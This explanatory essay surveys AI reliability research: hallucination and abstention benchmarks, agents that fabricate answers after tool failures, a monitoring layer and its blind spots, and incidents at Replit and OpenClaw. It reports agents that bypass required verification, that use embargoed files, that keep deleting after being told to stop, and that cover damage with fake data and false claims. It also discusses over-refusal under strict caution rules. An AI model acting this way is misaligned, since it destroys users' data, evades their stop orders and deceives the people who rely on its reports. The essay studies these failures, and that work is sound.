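A language model also uses softmax. It scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into confidences that the model uses to choose the next one. The theorem about ReLU networks does not cover language models, because their layers also multiply parts of the input by one another. Unlike the digit classifier, a language model can write "I don't know", and how often it does so depends on how its developers trained it.

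In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) traced how this changed over the early generations. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration. Some were raw models, trained only to predict text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, in many cases with human feedback.

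The questions came from five benchmarks. The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, solve anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer science questions, and transform text, for instance by rearranging a conference schedule. The researchers worded each question 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million answers. A program then sorted the answers into correct, avoidant and incorrect.

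An avoidant answer could be an explicit refusal or text that did not answer the question. The raw models mostly produced the second kind. Although this was hardly an admission of ignorance, a user could see at once that there was no answer. In the later models, correct answers became more common, and plausible wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance. Avoidance fell drastically from the smallest GPT-3 model to the later text-davinci-003, rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less. A larger share of the newer models' avoidant answers were explicit admissions of ignorance, but this improvement did not make up for the overall drop in avoidance.

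Nine of the raw models had a counterpart with the same original training plus the additional training. Zhou and colleagues compared these pairs to separate the effect of the extra training from that of size. The models with extra training avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers. Among the raw models, the larger ones gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones.

With a few weak exceptions, these models did not abstain more on harder questions. They also failed on some very easy ones, so there was no level of difficulty at which a user could rely on them to either answer correctly or abstain.

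In a separate study, Zhou and colleagues showed people the models' outputs and asked them to mark each one as correct, incorrect, avoidant or "unsure". Participants often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions that people could recognise as difficult. They caught enough errors for human checking to be a reliable safeguard only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer takes much less knowledge than finding one. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might do better in their own field. The study also left out models that use tools or elaborate reasoning, as most leading models now do.

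### The ratio and the error rate

To summarise the change, Zhou and colleagues use the ratio

incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect)

which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. They call a high value "ultracrepidarian", an old word for someone who gives opinions on matters beyond their knowledge. It is easy to confuse this ratio with the overall error rate, but the two can point in opposite directions. Suppose three invented models each answer 100 questions:

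| Model | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect | Overall error rate | Incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 10 | 10% | 17% |
| B | 70 | 10 | 20 | 20% | 67% |
| C | 92 | 0 | 8 | 8% | 100% |

Model C has the worst ratio but the lowest error rate. It gives no warning with any of its wrong answers. Five out of six of model A's failures are visible, but it leaves half the questions unanswered.

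The ratio is closely related to detection coverage. Subtracting it from 100 percent gives the share of a model's failures that the user can see, which is 83 percent for model A and zero for model C. A boiler with model C's profile would rarely break down but would never display a fault code when it did. The comparison with detection coverage is imperfect because some of a model's abstentions are false alarms on questions it would have answered correctly.

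### Facts that appear only once

On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the models answered "I don't know". Researchers call such plausible, confidently stated falsehoods hallucinations.

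Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations partly to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They show that hallucinations would arise even if this text contained no errors, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays the way it can work out an unfamiliar spelling from spellings it has seen.

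The argument builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, then about 20 percent of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the text doesn't contain. The model has still learned that such sentences continue with a date, so it gives one.

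The formal result is a lower bound on the hallucination rate of a pretrained model, and it holds with at least 99 percent probability:

hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *W* is the number of possible wrong answers and *N* is the number of training examples. For birthdays, *W* is 364. With *s* at 20 percent and *N* at 100 million, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, leaving a bound of 18 percent minus δ.

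The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how much probability the model gives to the answers it rates as likely and how often those answers occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, but later training can make it large again. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, but it would be badly miscalibrated in this sense. The bound therefore applies to a model that has only been pretrained and does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product.

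The bound also makes the simplifying assumption that each fact is independent of the others and has one correct answer, written in one way. For facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, the bound is close to zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong. But books and articles also often appear many times, in reading lists, on web pages and in other papers, and models are notorious for inventing references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be worse than databases at storing titles.

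### Why guessing pays

Later stages of training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact. According to Kalai and colleagues, they often don't, because of how developers measure success. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 5 percent chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, while abstaining is worth zero, so a model gets the highest expected score by always guessing.

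Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests, and only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on that test, an answer that does not help the user may score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors may score 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose between training methods and model versions. This plausibly selects for guessing, but the review shows only that the incentive exists, not how much of the guessing it causes.

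A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess is worth on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is more than zero only when p × (1 + L) is more than L, so the model should answer only if its confidence is above the threshold

t = L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of *L* = 3 for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is 75 percent. At 60 percent confidence, a guess scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average and abstaining scores 0, so the model should abstain. At 80 percent, a guess scores 0.2 on average, so the model should answer. The threshold is 90 percent with *L* = 9 and zero with no penalty, as on an ordinary test.

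The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. They therefore propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust as students do when they know how an exam is marked.

They tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a simple remedy for hallucination, each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44 to 14 percent, but it also lowered correct answers from 49 to 42 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy, and the same was true for the other three models. When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy raised the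 score of every model at every penalty. (With a penalty of zero, the models used the comparison to pick the better answer instead of abstaining.)

The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not nearly enough. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher.

### Do newer models abstain more?

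Zhou and colleagues' results might suggest that each generation of models abstains less than the one before. Two smaller OpenAI models show that this is not a rule. Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, first with the plain questions and then with an instruction to make a best guess because errors carried no penalty:

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
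|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Make a best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Make a best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, wrong answers make up 97 percent of o4-mini's failures and 25 percent of GPT-5-mini's, yet o4-mini would rank first on accuracy.

In the second pair of results, telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised the share of questions it answered by about 62 percentage points. Correct answers rose by about 6 points and wrong answers by about 56, so roughly one in eleven of the additional guesses was right. By the threshold formula, guesses that poor are worth making only if a wrong answer loses less than about a tenth of what a correct one gains, so most of the abstentions were well judged.

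The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compares models from different companies on a test with a penalty of 1. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models get no tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is Zhou and colleagues' ratio but with partially correct answers counted as failures.

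In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39 percent, but their hallucination rates were 81 and 64 percent. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is what a model would get by abstaining from every question. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led a later Artificial Analysis ranking with 33, and GPT-6 Astra then reached 44. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which lowered most models' scores by dropping questions that had become too easy. Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with 54. Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11 percent, and Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has a rate of only 4 percent.

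So some of the strongest models now abstain on most of the questions they cannot answer, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-4. The change is far from universal. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the new version, at 68 percent, but a score of 46. The difference means that it answers about 22 percent of the questions wrongly, which is about 69 percent of those it does not get right. That share is similar to those of GPT-5 and Grok 4 a year earlier. But because Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, it gives far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, which got about 49 percent of the questions wrong on the older version. It has moved towards the invented model C, in that it fails less often but its failures are still mostly subtle.

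Which of the two current leaders is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon's published score and hallucination rate imply that it gets about 59 percent of the questions right and 5 percent wrong. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 leads by 68 to 59. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer and the same answers, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

A model does not need to be very capable to have a low hallucination rate. Before the new version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' ranking, at 1 percent, though it is a tiny model that can hold only a fraction of the knowledge of the leading ones. To get a rate that low, a model has to abstain on nearly everything it does not know. *KGHaluBench* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison between two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which both correctly described 38.8 percent of the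 people and things in the test. Llama hallucinated on 30 percent and Gemma on 58.7 percent, because Llama abstained more often.

A model can also abstain too often. In the same test, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both declined about half the questions, and *KGHaluBench* warns that this severely limits a model's usefulness. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about terms and things that do not exist, found that among older open models, those best at declining questions about invented terms also tended to decline more questions about real ones.

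The wording of a question matters too. Across the six main models in *PhantomBench*, the hallucination rate was 33.4 percent when the models were asked what an invented term means, but only 16.2 percent when they were asked whether it exists. Asking what a term means presupposes that it exists, and the models often accepted that premise. They could evidently have recognised many of these terms as invented if they had been prompted to check.

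Abstention does not always increase from one version to the next. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, shows that Claude Mythos Preview did well on a difficult set of factual questions in 12 languages. It was "Unsure" on 55.2 percent of them and wrong on 12.1 percent. But Anthropic reports that its later Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. Mythos 5.1 gives more correct and more wrong answers, and its net score is slightly lower. OpenAI's figures show a clearer improvement, both before and after the company revised them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a rate of 12.2 percent, then changed these within hours to 2 and 9.4 percent.

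Abstaining is also easier on short factual questions, where a model either gives the fact or does not, than in long answers, where it can get most claims right and invent the rest. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test from early 2026 that uses three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Hallucination rates were much higher on this test, but larger and newer models did better. GPT-5-nano had a rate of 85.1 percent, the full-sized GPT-5 had 71.8 percent, and GPT-5.2 Thinking had 53.8 percent. This runs against the idea that larger models are always less reliable.

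Access to web search roughly halved the error rate of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the test, from about 60 to 30 percent. On research questions, it was most effective against the errors that are easiest to spot. References to sources that did not exist fell from 38.6 to 7 percent, while claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. A reader can discover an invented reference by searching for its title, but has to open and read a real source to discover that it doesn't support the claim.

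## What software agents do when a tool fails or a task should be left alone

An agent may rely on many tools, including web search, and any of them can fail. A conventional script handles a failed tool mechanically. Each program the script runs returns a number called an exit code, which is zero for success and nonzero for failure. If the programmer has set the script to exit on errors, it stops at the first nonzero code, and whoever started the script sees an error message.

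An agent's harness usually passes the error message to the model as text, and the model chooses what to do next. A design document for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, illustrates the benefit with a flight-booking tool that rejects any date in the past. If the model receives the error message, it can correct the date and book the flight without human help. Otherwise, it may send the same bad date three times and fail.

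The drawback is that an error no longer automatically stops the agent. The model might retry the call, find the data elsewhere or report that the data is unavailable, but it might also answer as though the call had worked.

### One truncated file

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to add up revenue figures. The tool that read the data returned only half the rows and no error message. The agent added up those rows and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the correct total was 48,750.

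Here the truncated read is the fault, the incomplete table in the agent's working notes is the error, and the reported total is the failure. The agent added correctly, and its answer looks like any other total. Anyone who put it in a budget would be using a figure about a third too low.

A script that adds up the column would probably also have printed 32,000, because the truncated read returned an exit code of zero, which signals success. The script would have caught the error only if its programmer had added a check on the number of rows. An agent might notice that something is missing without such a check, and Kaynar and colleagues measured how often agents do.

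### What agents did in 2,100 faulted runs

The researchers gave agents real files on a real operating system, real databases, a local web server with preset replies and a restricted command line. They wrote 30 tasks, which needed a minimum of two to seven tool calls depending on the task. Each task had a second route to the answer in case the first failed. A program between the agent and its tools triggered a fault the first time the agent made a particular call. Some faults came from the system itself, as when the operating system refused to open a locked file.

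Three of the nine kinds of fault (timeouts, network errors and locked databases) were temporary, and a retry had a 50 percent chance of working. The other six persisted however often the agent retried. Four models each went through 525 runs with faults: the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V4, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

A separate model compared each final answer with the correct one. It marked the run as correct, as a fabrication if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported result, or as an honest failure if the agent reported that it could not get the data or gave no answer. (When two other models graded a sample of runs in the same way, they agreed on 94 percent.) Overall, 45.6 percent of runs were correct, 17.3 percent ended in fabrication and 37.1 percent in honest failure. The results varied a lot with the fault:

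| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

The 38.3 percent figure for partial data is probably too low. The fault fired in 307 runs, but in 84 of them it changed nothing, for example because the data already had only one row. If all the fabrications came from the other 223 runs, about 56 percent of the agents that received partial data fabricated an answer.

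To check that the data itself was responsible, the researchers kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned:

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The share of honest failures hardly changed. When the tool returned a clear message that the data was unavailable, more agents got the correct answer, presumably because they looked for the data elsewhere. NASA's engineers discard corrupted packets for a similar reason.

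### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first receives it and bases its answer on that data, without retrying the call or mentioning a problem. When data was partial or malformed, agents repeated the faulted call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8 percent of those 554 ended in fabrication. The remaining 55 runs are too few to show whether more repeats would have helped.

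Agents made up answers less often when they had retried more, which doesn't support the idea that they do so after a string of failed retries, when they are running out of steps. Across the faults that persist, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated an answer in 20.7 percent of runs. Of the runs with three or more retries, 7 percent ended in fabrication and 82.2 percent in honest failure.

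Runs in which a call returns partial data all count as having few retries, because the call never visibly fails, and they raise the fabrication rate of the low-retry group. When the tool denied access outright, the fabrication rate was between 11 and 15 percent regardless of the number of retries. These results therefore don't show that retrying makes agents honest.

Written reasoning seems to protect against silent ingestion. Agents normally write out some reasoning before each action, where they can note that a result looks incomplete. In tests without this step, the share of correct answers stayed almost exactly the same, but agents reported fewer of their failures. Fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent overall and from 38 to 52 percent on partial data.

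An instruction to report missing data and never invent a value helped less. It lowered fabrication to 13.7 percent overall, and from 15 to 6 percent when the system denied permission. It did not help with partial data, which an agent can mistake for the whole file, and fabrication there went from 38 to 40 percent.

A second experiment supports the importance of an explicit error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts, such as an account balance, that it could get only from a tool that was certain to fail. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning, or if it declined but gave a false reason, such as a privacy policy that did not exist. Across 688 questions, 14.1 percent of responses were dishonest. None were dishonest when the tool's reply was marked as an error, but 45.3 percent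 were when the reply was marked "ok" and the word "REDACTED" replaced the value.

Some of these responses would not mislead anyone, because Sethi and colleagues also count answers that repeat the unusable value. A customer told that their balance is "#Zx!!" can see that something is wrong. Out-of-date values are harder to spot, and they led to dishonest responses in 18.6 percent of cases.

Truncated replies were the least harmful of the unmarked failures in this experiment, at 3.5 percent, whereas partial data was the worst fault in Kaynar and colleagues' study. The results probably differ because of what data remained. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the value the user had asked for, so the model had nothing to report, but a model given half a table of revenue can still add up the rows and report a total.

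Sethi and colleagues also examined nine software frameworks that companies use to build agents, and found that none of the standard instructions tell the model what to do when a tool fails. Requiring the model to start its answer with a status line of "OK" or "FAILED" reduced dishonest responses from 14.1 to 0.87 percent. Without that line, the model was a little like the digit classifier, which has no output for "not a digit".

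### Do more capable agents fail more subtly?

The results for the four models make it possible to test whether failures become subtler with capability. The last column gives fabrications as a share of all failures, which is the ratio Zhou and colleagues used for chatbots:

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
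| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |

The last column does not rise with the first, as it would be expected to if capability made failures subtler. The two most capable models have the highest and the lowest shares. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 solved about the same number of tasks, but Haiku's failures were three times as likely to be fabrications.

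The comparison between Haiku and the larger Llama model fits the claim best. Haiku solved nearly twice as many tasks and fabricated just as often, so all of its advantage came from fewer honest failures. Someone who switched from Llama to Haiku would see far fewer failures but would have to be more suspicious of the answers that looked fine. But DeepSeek-V4 had fewer total failures than either, and less than a third as many fabrications. The four models show that an agent can become more capable without its failures becoming subtler, but they are too few to rule out a weak tendency, and none was among the strongest available when the study appeared in November 2026.

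Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. By their measure, the type of fault accounts for 6.1 percent of the variation in fabrication and the model for 3.8 percent, but most of the variation comes from something else, such as differences between tasks or chance.

### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor to catch what the agents missed. It combines a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ordinary code. Once an error appears in a run, the model reviews every later step and can send the agent a correction, for instance when the agent keeps repeating a call that cannot succeed.

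Before the agent submits its answer, the code searches the tools' output for the answer's main figures and flags the answer if it finds none of them. For totals, averages and counts, the code repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved. The second model then checks only whether the agent has answered a different question from the one asked. If the monitor flags the answer, the agent can revise it once. An earlier version, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, rejected almost as many correct answers (39) as wrong ones (46).

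With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent and fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. The two Llama models gained the most. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its correct answers also fell by 5.7 percentage points.

The monitor was least effective on partial data, where agents fabricated most. It lowered fabrication there only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs it never intervened, because it acts only after an error and none appeared. Repeating the calculation doesn't help, because the available half of the table adds up to 32,000 every time.

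### Small errors over many steps

Each of these runs had one injected fault. A longer task gives an agent many more opportunities to go wrong. If every step has the same chance *e* of an undetected error, and errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − e)^n

If the chance of an error at each step, *e*, is 1 percent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18 percent, over 20 steps and 63 percent over 100. A script with that error rate that halted at every error would stop visibly in 18 percent of its 20-step runs. An agent that noticed none of its errors would finish every run, but 18 percent of those runs would contain an error. If checks caught nine out of ten errors, the chance of an undetected error in 20 steps would fall to about 2 percent.

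An early error can also affect everything after it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how an agent can leave a filter out of a database query, or use a wrong ID, and then build later steps on the result as if it were correct. The final result can be internally consistent but wrong, and the cause is hard to trace.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the assumption of independence a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. It finds that long runs tend either to go well or to fail completely. This may be because models tend to repeat mistakes they made earlier in a run, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports. That paper roughly estimates that this pattern accounts for 20 to 48 percent of agents' failures, depending on the benchmark.

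If errors cluster in this way, an error rate of 1 percent per step still produces an average of 0.2 errors per 20-step run. But fewer than 18 percent of runs contain an error, and those that do may contain several.

### Tasks that an agent should leave alone

In the tests with faulty tools, an agent did well if it found a way around the obstacle. The 78.1 percent figure for honest failures under "permission denied" depended partly on a rule that kept agents from changing a file's permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that rule, DeepSeek-V4's correct answers on the affected tasks rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent. Unlocking the file counts as a success in a test, but on a real computer somebody may have locked it on purpose.

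Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether agents know when not to act. They built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments with tools for things like email, travel and banking. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other is the same except for a single change that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask first:

- The request leaves out a detail, is ambiguous or contradicts itself.
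- The action has unusually high stakes.
- A necessary tool is missing or broken.
- The evidence conflicts, or a risk comes to light during the work.

An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of pairs, and the average was 45.7 percent. Requiring both makes these scores look worse than they are. On average, the models passed 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have done and 59.1 percent of those they should have left alone. Multiplying the two gives 48 percent, close to the average score for pairs. All 17 models predate the test's release in July 2026, and several of the companies have since released stronger ones.

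The models did best when a necessary tool was missing, getting an average of 67 percent of pairs right, and worst when the evidence conflicted, getting 28 percent right. As with faulty tools, they handled only the obvious problems well.

Liu and colleagues also sorted the runs on tasks that agents should have left alone by what the agent did and what it told the user:

| Did the agent go ahead? | Did it refuse or ask? | Share of runs |
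|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 59.9% |
| No | No | 17.8% |
| Yes | No | 19.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 2.6% |

In 17.8 percent of runs, the agent did no harm but did not clearly tell the user that it had held back. In 19.7 percent, it did the task, an ordinary subtle failure. The last group is small but the most misleading, because the agent did the task and then wrote as if it had declined.

In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only in a tool's output. In 74 percent of failures on these tasks, the agent had already received that output and went ahead anyway. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that agents mostly notice the problem but fail to act on it. That may be too strong, since a model can receive a warning without registering it. One task included location records that put a person on foot at two places 7 kilometres apart within ten minutes. None of the tested models flagged this, although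 a simple range test on walking speed would have caught it.

In other cases the model clearly did notice the restriction. GPT-5.4 opened a file whose first line marked it as confidential and under embargo. It repeated this, wrote that it would just do a brief internal-style analysis, and produced the protected content. Liu and colleagues call this half-acknowledgement, in which the model identifies the constraint and then rationalises breaking it.

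In another task, agents had instructions not to cancel a trip unless a tool had verified the traveller, but the tool returned an error every time. GPT-5 tried four times and then refused to cancel. GPT-5.5 tried five times and cancelled anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 never called the tool. It read the traveller's account record, treated that as verification and cancelled. A script that exits on error would have correctly stopped without cancelling, because it can't substitute another form of verification.

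In a third case, a user asked for a transfer of $5,000,000 from a personal bank account. Three models read the balance, which was $4,825.33, and ordered the transfer. The simulated bank rejected it for lack of funds. The models stopped, but only because a very simple check stopped them. (Liu and colleagues chose such cases to illustrate different kinds of failure, so they don't show how common each kind is.)

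Models that were better at completing tasks were not better at recognizing when to leave a task alone. If a model completed the task in a pair that called for action, it was, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain correctly on the other. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained more accurately than older ones, while newer DeepSeek models and most later versions of GPT-5 became better at acting and worse at abstaining.

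Telling an agent to be cautious can help it refuse flawed requests, but it can also make the agent refuse legitimate ones, much like the trade-off between missed faults and false alarms. When Liu and colleagues added a strict rule to check each request and refuse if anything was wrong, the share of pairs Gemini 3 Flash passed rose from 40.1 to 62.9 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and with the same rule it refused so many legitimate tasks that its score fell from 59.1 to 51.2 percent.

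### Replit, July 2025

Outside the laboratory, the user's instruction may be an agent's only sign that it should leave something alone. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. After about nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and had warned it eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

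Empty results from a set of database queries seem to have led the agent to run destructive commands. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked and violated his instructions. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce such an explanation whether or not it is true.

The conditions that allowed the deletion are clearer. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the app used the same database for development and live data. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that each of the agent's steps was plausible on its own and that no single action triggered a hard stop. The first claim is hard to accept for a command that destroys live data during a freeze. Replit's response suggests that the missing stop was the main problem, since the company began automatically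 separating development databases from live ones.

Lemkin could see that the data was gone. The subtle failure came when he asked whether he could get it back. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). If he had believed the agent, he would have lost the data permanently. SaaStr says that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. It apparently lacked the relevant fact but answered confidently anyway, much as the chatbots did when asked about "PGGB".

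Huang writes that the agent also invented 4,000 user records to cover up the damage. The Register's report, which is closer to the events, lists a database of 4,000 fictional people as a separate error. According to that report, Lemkin complained about fake data and fake reports before he discovered the deletion. He believed the agent was using them to hide bugs in the app.

### OpenClaw, February 2026

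Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to delete. She told it, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting messages. In a screenshot that Willison (2026) describes, Yue asks the agent at 6:00 pm what it is doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she tells it to stop. It carries on, and one of its commands includes a note to "keep looping until we clear everything old".

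IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that Yue ran to the computer hosting the agent and killed all its processes. By then, the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). It had displayed its commands on her phone as it worked but had not warned her that anything was wrong.

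Yue blamed compaction. When a conversation approaches the limit on how much text a language model can take in at once, the harness replaces it with a summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary left out her instruction. That would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why her later messages failed to stop it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the first part of the incident with the model gpt-oss-120b, using a simulated inbox and almost the same instruction. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing. After compaction, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions.

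The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 percent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 percent). Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction was probably not the only cause.

How much a summary loses depends heavily on the model that writes it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) gave coding agents three kinds of rules and asked for summaries that preserved the user's constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51.

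In 44 real sessions between users and agents, the same study found that compaction lost 6.2 percent of users' requirements for what to build, but 36.8 percent of their instructions about what not to do or touch. An agent that loses a required feature can often infer it from the code it has already written, but it can't tell from a file's contents that it was supposed to leave the file alone.

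## Driverless cars that stop and driverless cars that keep going

Road crews put out cones to keep drivers out of a lane, much as Summer Yue told her agent to leave her emails alone. In 2026, driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, failed subtly when they repeatedly drove between the cones and on through the roadworks. The same fleet had failed hard a few months earlier, when cars stopped in the middle of intersections during a power cut in San Francisco and stayed there.

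### Where a car may drive and how it should stop

Every driverless car has an operational design domain, the set of conditions its developer designed it to drive in. These conditions may include certain streets, speeds, times of day and kinds of weather. The term comes from J3016, a standard by the engineering association SAE International that also defines the levels of driving automation.

A developer can change a car's operating domain within a day. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a notice that Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the cars' "approved scope of operation" and keep them away from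 faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This made the cars less likely to meet a flood, though no better at handling one.

When a car cannot or should not continue its trip, it should reach what the J3016 standard calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The car has to find this safe state in moving traffic. A parking space or the shoulder is usually best, though the standard also allows the car to stop in its lane. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that he has been pushing for four years to add a minimum requirement to the definition. At level 4, a car must reach this condition without human help, while at level 3 a person must be ready to take over. Smith writes that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

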